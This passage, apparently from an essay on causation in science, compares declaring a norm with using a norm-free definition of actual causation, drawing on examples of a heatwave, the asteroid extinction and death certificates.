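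Another way is to declare the norm, as WHO does. This works well for tables that need exactly one cause per death, because coders in Peru and Norway can apply the same rule. But the resulting claim can't establish whether the rule is a good one, and it may mislead anyone who doesn't know about the rule. Declaring the norm would also do little for the heatwave. The executive might accept the claim "Given a norm against emissions, emissions caused the heatwave", but he would learn nothing about the weather from it that he couldn't learn from the dependence claim.

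The remaining option is to use a definition of actual causation without norms. With a suitable model, such a definition can count the asteroid as the cause of the extinction and the eruptions as a backup. It also lets scientists say which process took place, which matters to both paleontologists and coroners. However, theorists still disagree about which definition is correct, and the result can depend on which variables the model includes. Such a definition also produces a long list of causes. Emissions, high pressure and sunshine would all count as causes of the heatwave, and a coroner would have to treat the carpet, the fracture and the pneumonia alike on a death certificate.

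No single option suits all of these claims. Researchers studying extreme weather can name the comparison and still learn almost everything they wanted to find out. Mortality statistics need a declared rule. A norm-free definition is most useful when a backup cause was waiting and the question is what actually happened, as with the asteroid. Scientists don't need to rely on an unstated view of what is normal in any of these cases.
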